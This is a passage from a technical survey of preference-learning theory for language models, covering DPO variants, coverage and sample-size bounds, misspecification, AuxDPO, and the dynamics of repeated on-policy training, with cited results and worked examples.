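$$\beta\log Z(x) - r(x,y_0) = -\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)}.$$

The reference model is fixed, so the objective becomes the DPO loss plus $-\eta\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)$, an SFT loss on the baseline's answers. When the baseline is the distribution of chosen answers, this is the SFT term that NVIDIA and Yuan added to DPO.

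Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and depends only on how well the data covers the comparison policy and the baseline. They set both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the weight on the SFT loss falls as $1/n$. Less pessimism is needed as $n$ grows because more labels reduce the uncertainty.

Swapping the maximum and minimum requires a condition close to convexity. Roughly, for any two reward functions in the model's range, there must be a third that does at least as well as a weighted average of the two. Linear reward models meet this condition, but neural networks generally don't. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without it. In a version of their four-answer example, the learner can choose between only two policies, each favouring a different rare answer. Both policies give the same probabilities to every answer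 in the data, so the SFT loss is the same for both.

This rules out a proof for all models, but limiting a model to two policies is very restrictive. A language model could make both rare answers less likely, and the SFT loss would push it to do so. Adding an SFT loss removes the problem in the three-answer example that showed how little DPO constrains unseen answers.

The experiments show modest benefits. GPT-4 compared answers to 150 held-out prompts and preferred the model trained with the SFT loss to the plain DPO model 56% of the time in one pair of 7-billion-parameter models and 54% in another. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. Liu and colleagues also tested a Gemma model on maths, science questions and programming, with scores in per cent:

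| Test | Before | DPO | DPO with SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| ARC, easy questions | 75.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| ARC, hard questions | 45.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| MBPP, programming | 50.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| MBPP Plus, stricter checks | 44.2 | 43.9 | 46.3 |

Plain DPO hardly lowered any of these scores, probably partly because beta was high, at 0.5. The results therefore don't show that the SFT loss protects abilities that DPO would damage. The gain in maths may have come from imitating good answers.

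### When the source of the answers is unknown

χPO's guarantee requires the reference model to have written the answers, and the SFT guarantee requires a baseline that the data covers. Neither is easy to check for a dataset such as UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models, including GPT-4. Developers training a smaller model usually can't calculate the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to those answers.

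Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee that doesn't need this information. It applies to their method, which trains several adapters on separate parts of the data and combines them by taking the lowest probability. Suppose each adapter has a one-in-four chance of underestimating an answer's reward, independently of the others. The chance that all of them overestimate it is then 42% with 3 adapters, but less than one in a million with 51. The lowest estimate is therefore almost certain to be pessimistic if there are enough adapters.

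The proof covers only a finite list of prompts and answers, with a separate adjustable probability for each combination. With 1,000 prompts, 10 answers each and a 5% risk of failure, it requires 51 adapters, but the language models used only 2 or 3. The theorem also uses the lowest probability of each whole answer, while the main experiments used the lowest probability of each token, which is faster.

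The table shows how the number of pairs each of the three methods needs to reduce the shortfall to $\epsilon$ grows in this simple setting, ignoring constants and logarithms. $X$ is the number of prompts, $A$ the number of answers and $C$ the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

| Method | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| χPO | $e^{4R}\,C^2 X A/\epsilon^2$ |
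| DPO with SFT loss | $e^{4R}\,C^4 X A/\epsilon^2$ |
| Lowest of several adapters | $e^{R}\,C\,X A^2/\epsilon^2$ |

Barla and colleagues report $e^{2R}$ for χPO, but solving the χPO bound for the number of pairs gives $e^{4R}$. Their own method depends least on coverage and most on the number of possible answers. For free text, that number is so large that the guarantee has no direct numerical use for a chatbot. They say the most important open question is finding a guarantee for general models when the origin of the answers is unknown.

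The experiments on UltraFeedback compared each method at its best stopping point, by win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. The combined adapters won 76.1% with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral. χPO won 70.7% and 82.8%, and DPO with an SFT loss won 69.7% and 72.4%. The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points. The order fits the theory, but combining several models can also improve answers for reasons unrelated to pessimism.

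### Why large reward gaps are costly

All three bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. This comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers differ in reward by 7, the worse one wins about once in 1,100 comparisons, and if they differ by 8, about once in 3,000. A few hundred comparisons will usually include no win for the worse answer, so they cannot show whether the gap is 7 or 8.

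Estimating a reward gap of $d$ from $m$ comparisons of the same two answers has a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}}, \qquad p = \sigma(d).$$

A standard error of 0.1 takes 400 comparisons when the answers are equally good and about 110,000 when the gap is 7.

This uncertainty is harmless if we only need to know which of the two answers is better, but it matters when two good answers have each been compared only with the same poor one. Both win almost every time, so the labels give little evidence about which good answer is better. A model can therefore learn to avoid bad answers from pairs with very wide gaps, but not how to choose among good ones.

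The bound for χPO includes a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the reward range. When $R$ is 7, this factor is about 1.2 million. Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence on $R$ intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Barla and colleagues cite a conjecture that no method can avoid it with a fixed dataset. They also cite work from 2025 in which collecting new comparisons during training made the factor much less important.

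### Drawing fresh answers during training

If a fixed dataset covers good answers poorly, its coverage stays poor throughout training. In online training, a judge labels new answers from the current policy, so good answers that were once rare become common in the data as the policy improves.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that this can greatly reduce the labelling needed. They study simple policies that multiply the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$ and rescale them, where $\phi$ is a known list of features and only $\theta$ is learned. The target is the best policy for the RLHF objective. $C(r)$ is now the worst coverage of that target by any policy whose parameters are within distance $r$ of the target's.

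If the current policy is at distance $r_k$, one round of DPO on a fresh batch brings it to a distance of at most about

$$r_{k+1} = \sqrt{\frac{C(r_k)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the batch size divided by a constant. A shorter distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. Take the crude upper limit $C(r) = e^{2r}$, with $m = 1{,}000$ and a starting distance of 4. Over four rounds, the distance falls to 1.73, 0.18, 0.038 and 0.033. Using all four batches at once, with answers only from the starting policy, gives 0.86.

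The first batch has to be large enough to guarantee progress. With $m = 100$, the formula gives a distance of 5.5 after the first round, which is worse than the starting point.

Kim and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better offline in the worst case. If the starting policy's coverage is $C$ and the required distance is $\epsilon$, any method restricted to that policy's answers needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ pairs. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\epsilon)$, where $R$ now limits the size of $\theta$. Ignoring constants, that is about 39,000 pairs instead of a million when $C$ is 10,000, $R$ is 5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Under a slightly stronger coverage assumption, they find that batches should be large at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters, but can be smaller in between.

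On-policy sampling still has to find a good answer before the model can learn from it. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier proofs that, in the worst case, this takes roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient. Deliberate exploration can help, and exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, encourages it by reversing the sign of the SFT term. Online, the model should try uncertain answers because a judge will label them, but it should avoid them offline, where nobody will check them. Huang and colleagues note that XPO's guarantee, unlike the one for the offline SFT loss, doesn't need convexity.

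Another remedy is to choose some of the answers in advance. Kim and colleagues construct a fixed distribution of prompts and answers that makes the learned preferences as precise as possible across all features. If half of each batch comes from this distribution and half from the current policy, two rounds are enough and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. The construction requires the feature list $\phi$ and a separate calculation for every prompt, so it is not yet practical for language models.

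Experiments mostly favour online training. Kim and colleagues cite eight earlier studies in which it significantly outperformed training on fixed human feedback. In their own experiments, on-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO and improved steadily from round to round. One exception is the larger Apertus 1.5 model, which gave short, brittle answers after online DPO alone.

The choice of reference model also matters when training runs for several rounds. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference and reaches the optimum, the policy after $K$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$, the same as after one round with beta divided by $K$. Kim and colleagues therefore advise keeping the original reference model. NVIDIA replaced it in each of three rounds, which in this idealised case would be equivalent to one round with a third of the stated beta.

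Fresh answers improve coverage but do not correct the judge's errors. The proofs assume that labels follow the true reward exactly. If the labels follow the judge's own preferences instead, the policy will converge on those preferences, and it may do so with fewer labels when training is online.

### Scores that the label does not measure

All these guarantees concern the average reward behind the labels, so a model can satisfy them while its other scores fall.

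The guarantees also depend on which prompts the model is given. Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to new prompts by multiplying the bound by the largest ratio between a prompt's frequency in use and its frequency in training. If one kind of prompt is ten times as common in use as in training, the bound becomes at least ten times as large. If a kind of prompt appears in use but never in training, the bound is infinite.

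For a score outside the label, the distance from the reference model gives some protection. Let $g$ be any score between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer is correct. Pinsker's inequality limits how much its average can change, in either direction:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\Big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{2}}.$$

| KL divergence | Largest possible change in the score |
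|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1 point |
| 0.02 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 50 points |
| 2 or more | no limit |

At a KL divergence of 2, the inequality allows accuracy to fall from 100% to zero, so it guarantees nothing at the distances where chat quality often peaks. A sharper inequality, with $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$ on the right-hand side, still allows a change of 93 percentage points at the same divergence. These are worst cases, in which all the lost probability comes from correct answers.

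The inequality is more useful when the developer measures the KL divergence on the prompts that matter instead of the training prompts. For a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, the divergence between the two models' probabilities for the letters is easy to calculate exactly. If it averages 0.0008 over a knowledge test, the expected accuracy of randomly sampled answers on that test can't have changed by more than 2 points. This limit doesn't apply if the test always takes the most probable letter, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two letters with nearly equal probabilities.

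## Why more labels may not help

The guarantees for χPO and for DPO with an SFT loss assume that the model can express the right policy. If no setting of its parameters gives that policy, the model is misspecified, and DPO finds the closest policy it can. With more labels, DPO can estimate that closest policy more precisely, but the closest policy is still just as far from the right one.

### The closest reward a model can express

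A reward function can be represented as a single point in a space with one dimension for every combination of prompt and answer. Changing a policy's parameters moves its implicit reward over a surface in that space, which has at most as many dimensions as the model has parameters. Even billions of parameters are far fewer than the number of possible answers, so most reward functions lie off the surface.

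Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO picks the point $r$ on the surface that minimises

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons between two answers in the data, $p^*$ is the true chance that the first answer wins, and $p_r$ is the chance implied by $r$. The result follows because the expected DPO loss on a pair equals this divergence plus a label-randomness term that does not depend on the policy.

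If the true reward lies on the surface, every divergence can be zero at once and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another, and the counts determine which pair is fitted less well. Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would produce the same policy.

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyse a broad family of losses, including DPO and IPO, without relying on DPO's derivation. They still assume that one policy minimises the expected loss on every pair separately. If so, the best policy is the same whichever pairs the developer collects.

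Under that assumption, their bound depends on coverage and on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. DPO's loss curves about 38 times less at a margin of 5 than at zero, so a policy can have nearly the lowest possible loss and still be far from the right margin. IPO's squared loss curves equally everywhere, and IPO did better in their summarisation tests. Constant curvature makes it easier to find the minimum accurately, but that doesn't help if the minimum is in the wrong place.

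### Three answers and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues show how badly this can turn out, using an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where each answer has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1.

Raising the parameter $\theta$ makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. Answer 3 always stays between them, so no value of $\theta$ gives the correct order, which is 2, 1, 3 from best to worst. Suppose the data compares answers 1 and 3 fifty times, and each of the other two pairs five times. Answer 1 usually beats answer 3, and the only way to fit those fifty comparisons is to raise $\theta$, which makes answer 2, the best answer, less likely.

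With beta at 1, the DPO loss is lowest at $\theta = 0.40$. The table shows the expected loss per label before and after training.

| Pair | Comparisons | How often the better answer wins | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 3 | 50 | 73% | 0.693 | 0.621 |
| 2 over 1 | 5 | 73% | 0.693 | 0.956 |
| 2 over 3 | 5 | 88% | 0.693 | 0.865 |
| All pairs | 60 | – | 0.693 | 0.669 |

The overall loss improves, but the policy now gives the worst answer more often than the best one. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO moves in the right direction:

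| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, counts of 5, 5 and 50 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.895 |
| IPO, counts of 5, 5 and 50 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.969 |
| DPO, equal counts | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| IPO, equal counts | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.03 |

DPO lowers the average reward whenever the data compares answers 1 and 3 more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. IPO does less harm in this case, mainly because it changes the policy less, and it also raises the average reward less when the counts are equal. With the unequal counts, DPO-Positive ends at the same policy as IPO.

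RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward in this way. The starting policy has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy that beats it on the RLHF objective must have at least as high an average reward. In this example, RLHF at a beta of 1 would reach an average reward of about 1.42. Poor coverage doesn't explain DPO's failure, since the starting policy gives each answer a third of the time.

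### What this means for trade-offs

The same thing could happen between kinds of prompt. If most pairs concern chat and few concern refusals, and the two push shared parameters in opposite directions, DPO can lower the total loss by fitting the chat pairs better and the refusal pairs worse, even if all the labels are correct.

An ordinary validation set would not reveal the problem because it has the same mix of pairs. In the three-answer example, accuracy on new labels rises from 50% to 64%, although the correct ranking would score 74%. Calculating the loss separately for each kind of prompt works better. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, so a group needs a closer look if its average loss rises above that while the total loss falls. A few confident mistakes can also cause this, so it helps to check what share of the group's pairs the model ranks correctly.

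One remedy is to change the proportions by collecting more of the rare pairs or giving them more weight. Group-robust DPO automatically gives a group more weight when its loss is high. Equal weights aren't always right, because they still lead to a compromise between the groups, and a developer may care more about one of them. Developers can also let training change more of the model's parameters. If the rare group then improves without any new labels, limited capacity was probably part of the problem.

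### How limited language models are in practice

Given enough training, models with billions of parameters can usually fit every pair in a dataset of 100,000, so the one-parameter example exaggerates the problem. But developers often train only small adapters or a few layers. They also stop early, which, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, amounts to limiting how far the parameters can move. A model that could fit every pair in principle may therefore have to compromise in practice.

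*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how little a typical run changes the order of the answers. Its ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The accuracy usually reported in training logs compares implicit rewards instead.

"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" describes training GPT-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's preference data. In the Pythia run it covers in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model misordered by the time validation loss reached its lowest point. The loss fell mostly because DPO widened the margins on pairs that were already in the right order.

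The starting order explains much of this. If the reference model makes the rejected answer $e^c$ times as likely as the chosen one, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

With beta at 0.1, if the rejected answer starts 100 times as likely as the preferred one, the loss on that pair must fall to 0.49 before the two are equally likely. For long answers, the ratio can easily be $e^{50}$, and the loss would then have to fall to 0.007.

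Most of the finished models that Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested, including some trained with RLHF, had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of these datasets, four well-known chat models scored 40% to 42%, while perfect optimisation would typically have given 93% to 99%. Length explains part of the gap, because longer answers are usually less probable, yet people often prefer them. Dividing by length raised the scores to 53% or 54%.

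Because training stops early, these results don't show that the models couldn't learn to order the pairs correctly. Low ranking accuracy isn't necessarily a fault either. In the Pythia experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, then win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Training until the model ordered every pair correctly would probably produce a worse model.

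### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, starts from what RLHF does when beta is large and the policy stays close to the reference model. The RLHF solution then changes the parameters by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each change in the parameters affects the policy. The reward matters only through the average in this formula. Adding an adjustment $\delta(x,y)$ to the reward therefore makes no difference to the RLHF policy if

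$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

AuxDPO adds an adjustment to the implicit reward of each answer and learns these adjustments together with the policy. They account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent, so training no longer distorts the policy to fit that part.

In the three-answer example, the condition requires answers 1 and 2 to have the same adjustment. Adding an adjustment of 1.5, relative to answer 3, to their implicit rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 gives the true rewards of 1 and 2. Every pair now fits exactly, so AuxDPO reaches an average reward of 1.20 with either set of counts. This is still below RLHF's 1.42 because the formula holds only for small changes to the policy.

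Applying this to a language model is harder. The condition has one equation for every trainable parameter, and a batch contains only a few answers. With billions of parameters, the gradients for those answers are almost certainly independent, so only adjustments of zero satisfy the condition exactly. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty and add a term that keeps the adjustments away from zero. The proof doesn't cover this version. AuxDPO also used 82 GB of memory on most of the GPUs when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 29 GB for DPO.

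The results are still strong. The team trained the Llama model on either UltraFeedback or questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on MMLU-Pro after training, including five of the ten subjects reported.

| Training data and test | Before | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, all subjects | 25.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |
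| UltraFeedback, all subjects | 25.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| UltraFeedback, biology | 55.9 | 52.4 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 75.1 |
| UltraFeedback, history | 38.1 | 32.6 | 38.3 | 40.4 | 47.4 |
| UltraFeedback, law | 27.3 | 23.6 | 27.9 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| UltraFeedback, maths | 11.8 | 16.5 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 22.3 |
| UltraFeedback, engineering | 10.2 | 17.8 | 26.0 | 28.5 | 32.2 |

DPO on UltraFeedback raised the overall score slightly but lowered the scores in five of the ten subjects. Misspecification could produce this kind of trade-off, and AuxDPO raised the score in every subject. But Gopalan and colleagues don't report how many training pairs concerned each subject, so it is unclear whether the subjects whose scores fell had few comparisons.

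The 19-point rise in the biology score is also surprising, because the training data was general chat. The starting scores in engineering and maths are close to the 10% expected from guessing, so the model may have learned to give answers in a form the test could read.

The team also varied how much of the model they trained, with 20 random seeds for each setting. AuxDPO clearly beat DPO when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, which fits the theory. It also often beat DPO when all the parameters were trainable, where the theory predicts less need for it. Part of the benefit may therefore come from something simpler, such as the adjustments weakening DPO's push on each pair.

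### When RLHF comes out ahead

RLHF can be misspecified because either the reward model or the policy may be too limited. Shi and colleagues work out whether RLHF or DPO performs better in each case, still assuming unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. They score each method's policy on the RLHF objective with the true reward.

| What the models can't express | Better method |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Tie |
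| The best policy | RLHF, or a tie |
| The true reward | DPO, or a tie |
| Either, but both models can express the same rewards | Tie, though online DPO can beat both |
| Either, and one model can express more than the other | Depends on the case |

An example with three answers shows why more labels may not help. Answers 1 and 2 have the same high reward and answer 3 has a reward of zero, but the model's features place answer 3 exactly halfway between the other two. If the policy is limited to these features and all pairs are equally common, DPO leaves it unchanged, because answer 1's wins over answer 3 push the policy's parameter one way and answer 2's wins push it back. RLHF with the true reward and a small beta would train the policy to choose one of the good answers almost every time.

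If the reward model has the limitation and the policy doesn't, the result is reversed. The reward model gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF has nothing to optimise, while DPO finds the best policy.

Shi and colleagues think the policy is more likely than the reward model to limit performance when the two are the same size. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while a policy has to choose each token and so must also estimate how well the reference model is likely to complete the answer from there.

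In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, RLHF did better than online DPO when it had the true reward and half the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO did better when the whole policy was trainable but only the reward model's last block and output layer were. When both models were restricted, RLHF did worse, probably because its reward model was too weak.

The theory leaves out how hard each objective is to optimise. In Rafailov and colleagues' film review test, DPO beat PPO even when PPO used the true reward. A perfect optimiser with that reward would have done at least as well as DPO, so PPO must not have reached the best policy.

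RLHF may also need fewer labels than DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model's squared error on this task shrinks as $k\log d/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels, but DPO's shrinks only as $d/n$. DPO's error shrinks more slowly because choosing the first token well requires predicting the second, which makes many more features relevant.

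The paper cites evidence that 4% to 8% of features matter in practice. With 4,096 features, the formulas give RLHF only about a two- or threefold advantage, ignoring constants. Achieving that advantage also requires an estimator that is impractical to compute. However, in the paper's tests with 1,000 to 9,000 labels, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, especially when labels were few.

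### How the mix of answers changes the ranking

The choice of pairs can matter even for a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, such a policy has the same DPO optimum whichever pairs the developer samples. But when people disagree in ways that model can't describe, no single reward fits every pair, and the optimum is again a compromise that can depend on which pairs the developer samples.

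In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on IPO, which rewards an answer for how often it beats answers drawn from $\mu$, the distribution behind the data. They prove that whenever one answer beats every other by majority vote, some choice of $\mu$ makes IPO favour it, but no single $\mu$ works for every such set of preferences.

In the earlier example, where answers X, Y and Z were equally common, X beat both of the others by 60% to 40%, but Y ranked first because it beat Z easily. If Z makes up less than a quarter of the answers, X ranks first with both DPO and IPO. Removing very poor answers from a dataset can therefore change which of the good answers the model prefers, even if the remaining labels stay the same.

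### When a model's outputs feed the next round

In repeated training, each round's policy partly determines the pairs used in the next round. Chen, He and colleagues describe this with two settings, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. A share $\lambda$ of the new answers comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The new reference model is proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, where $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, so it is the original model when $\alpha$ is 0 and the current policy when $\alpha$ is 1.

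Trouble can arise when preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose each of three answers beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, and the original model gives all three equally often. The best answer to whatever the policy now favours is always another one, and repeated DPO keeps circling instead of settling if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{16\,a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

With 60–40 preferences, a beta of 0.1 and only fresh answers, the left-hand side of the formula is 5.3 even if the reference model never changes. Either keeping fresh answers below 43% of the total or raising beta above 0.23 would make training stable. The formula assumes that every round trains to the optimum with unlimited labels, so real runs should circle less.

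When preferences have a consistent order, the danger is that the policy loses its variety. Under the Bradley–Terry model, repeated DPO with an unrestricted policy ends at

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.9, this is the same as a single round with a tenth of the beta. With $\alpha$ at 1, the effective beta keeps shrinking, as in the idealised version of NVIDIA's three rounds, and the model eventually gives the same answer every time. Chen, He and colleagues prove that IPO collapses in a similar way.

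They tested IPO's behaviour in simulations based on human ratings of chatbot answers, without training a language model. For each pair of answers, they picked one quality at random, such as correctness, and turned the difference in ratings for that quality into a preference. Larger values of $\alpha$, more fresh answers and a weaker KL penalty led to larger oscillations and less variety. But only 118 of the 5,042 sets of preferences contained cycles, so loss of variety is probably a more common risk than oscillation.

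Fresh answers can also correct an unbalanced dataset. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, DPO with the unequal counts lowered the average reward to 0.895. If the developer then draws unlimited new pairs from that policy and repeats DPO with the original reference model, the average reward rises to 1.09. Another round raises it to 1.22, and it eventually levels off at about 1.36, close to RLHF's 1.42. In Shi and colleagues' symmetric example, fresh pairs don't help, because the policy starts out balanced and every new batch pulls it equally in both directions.
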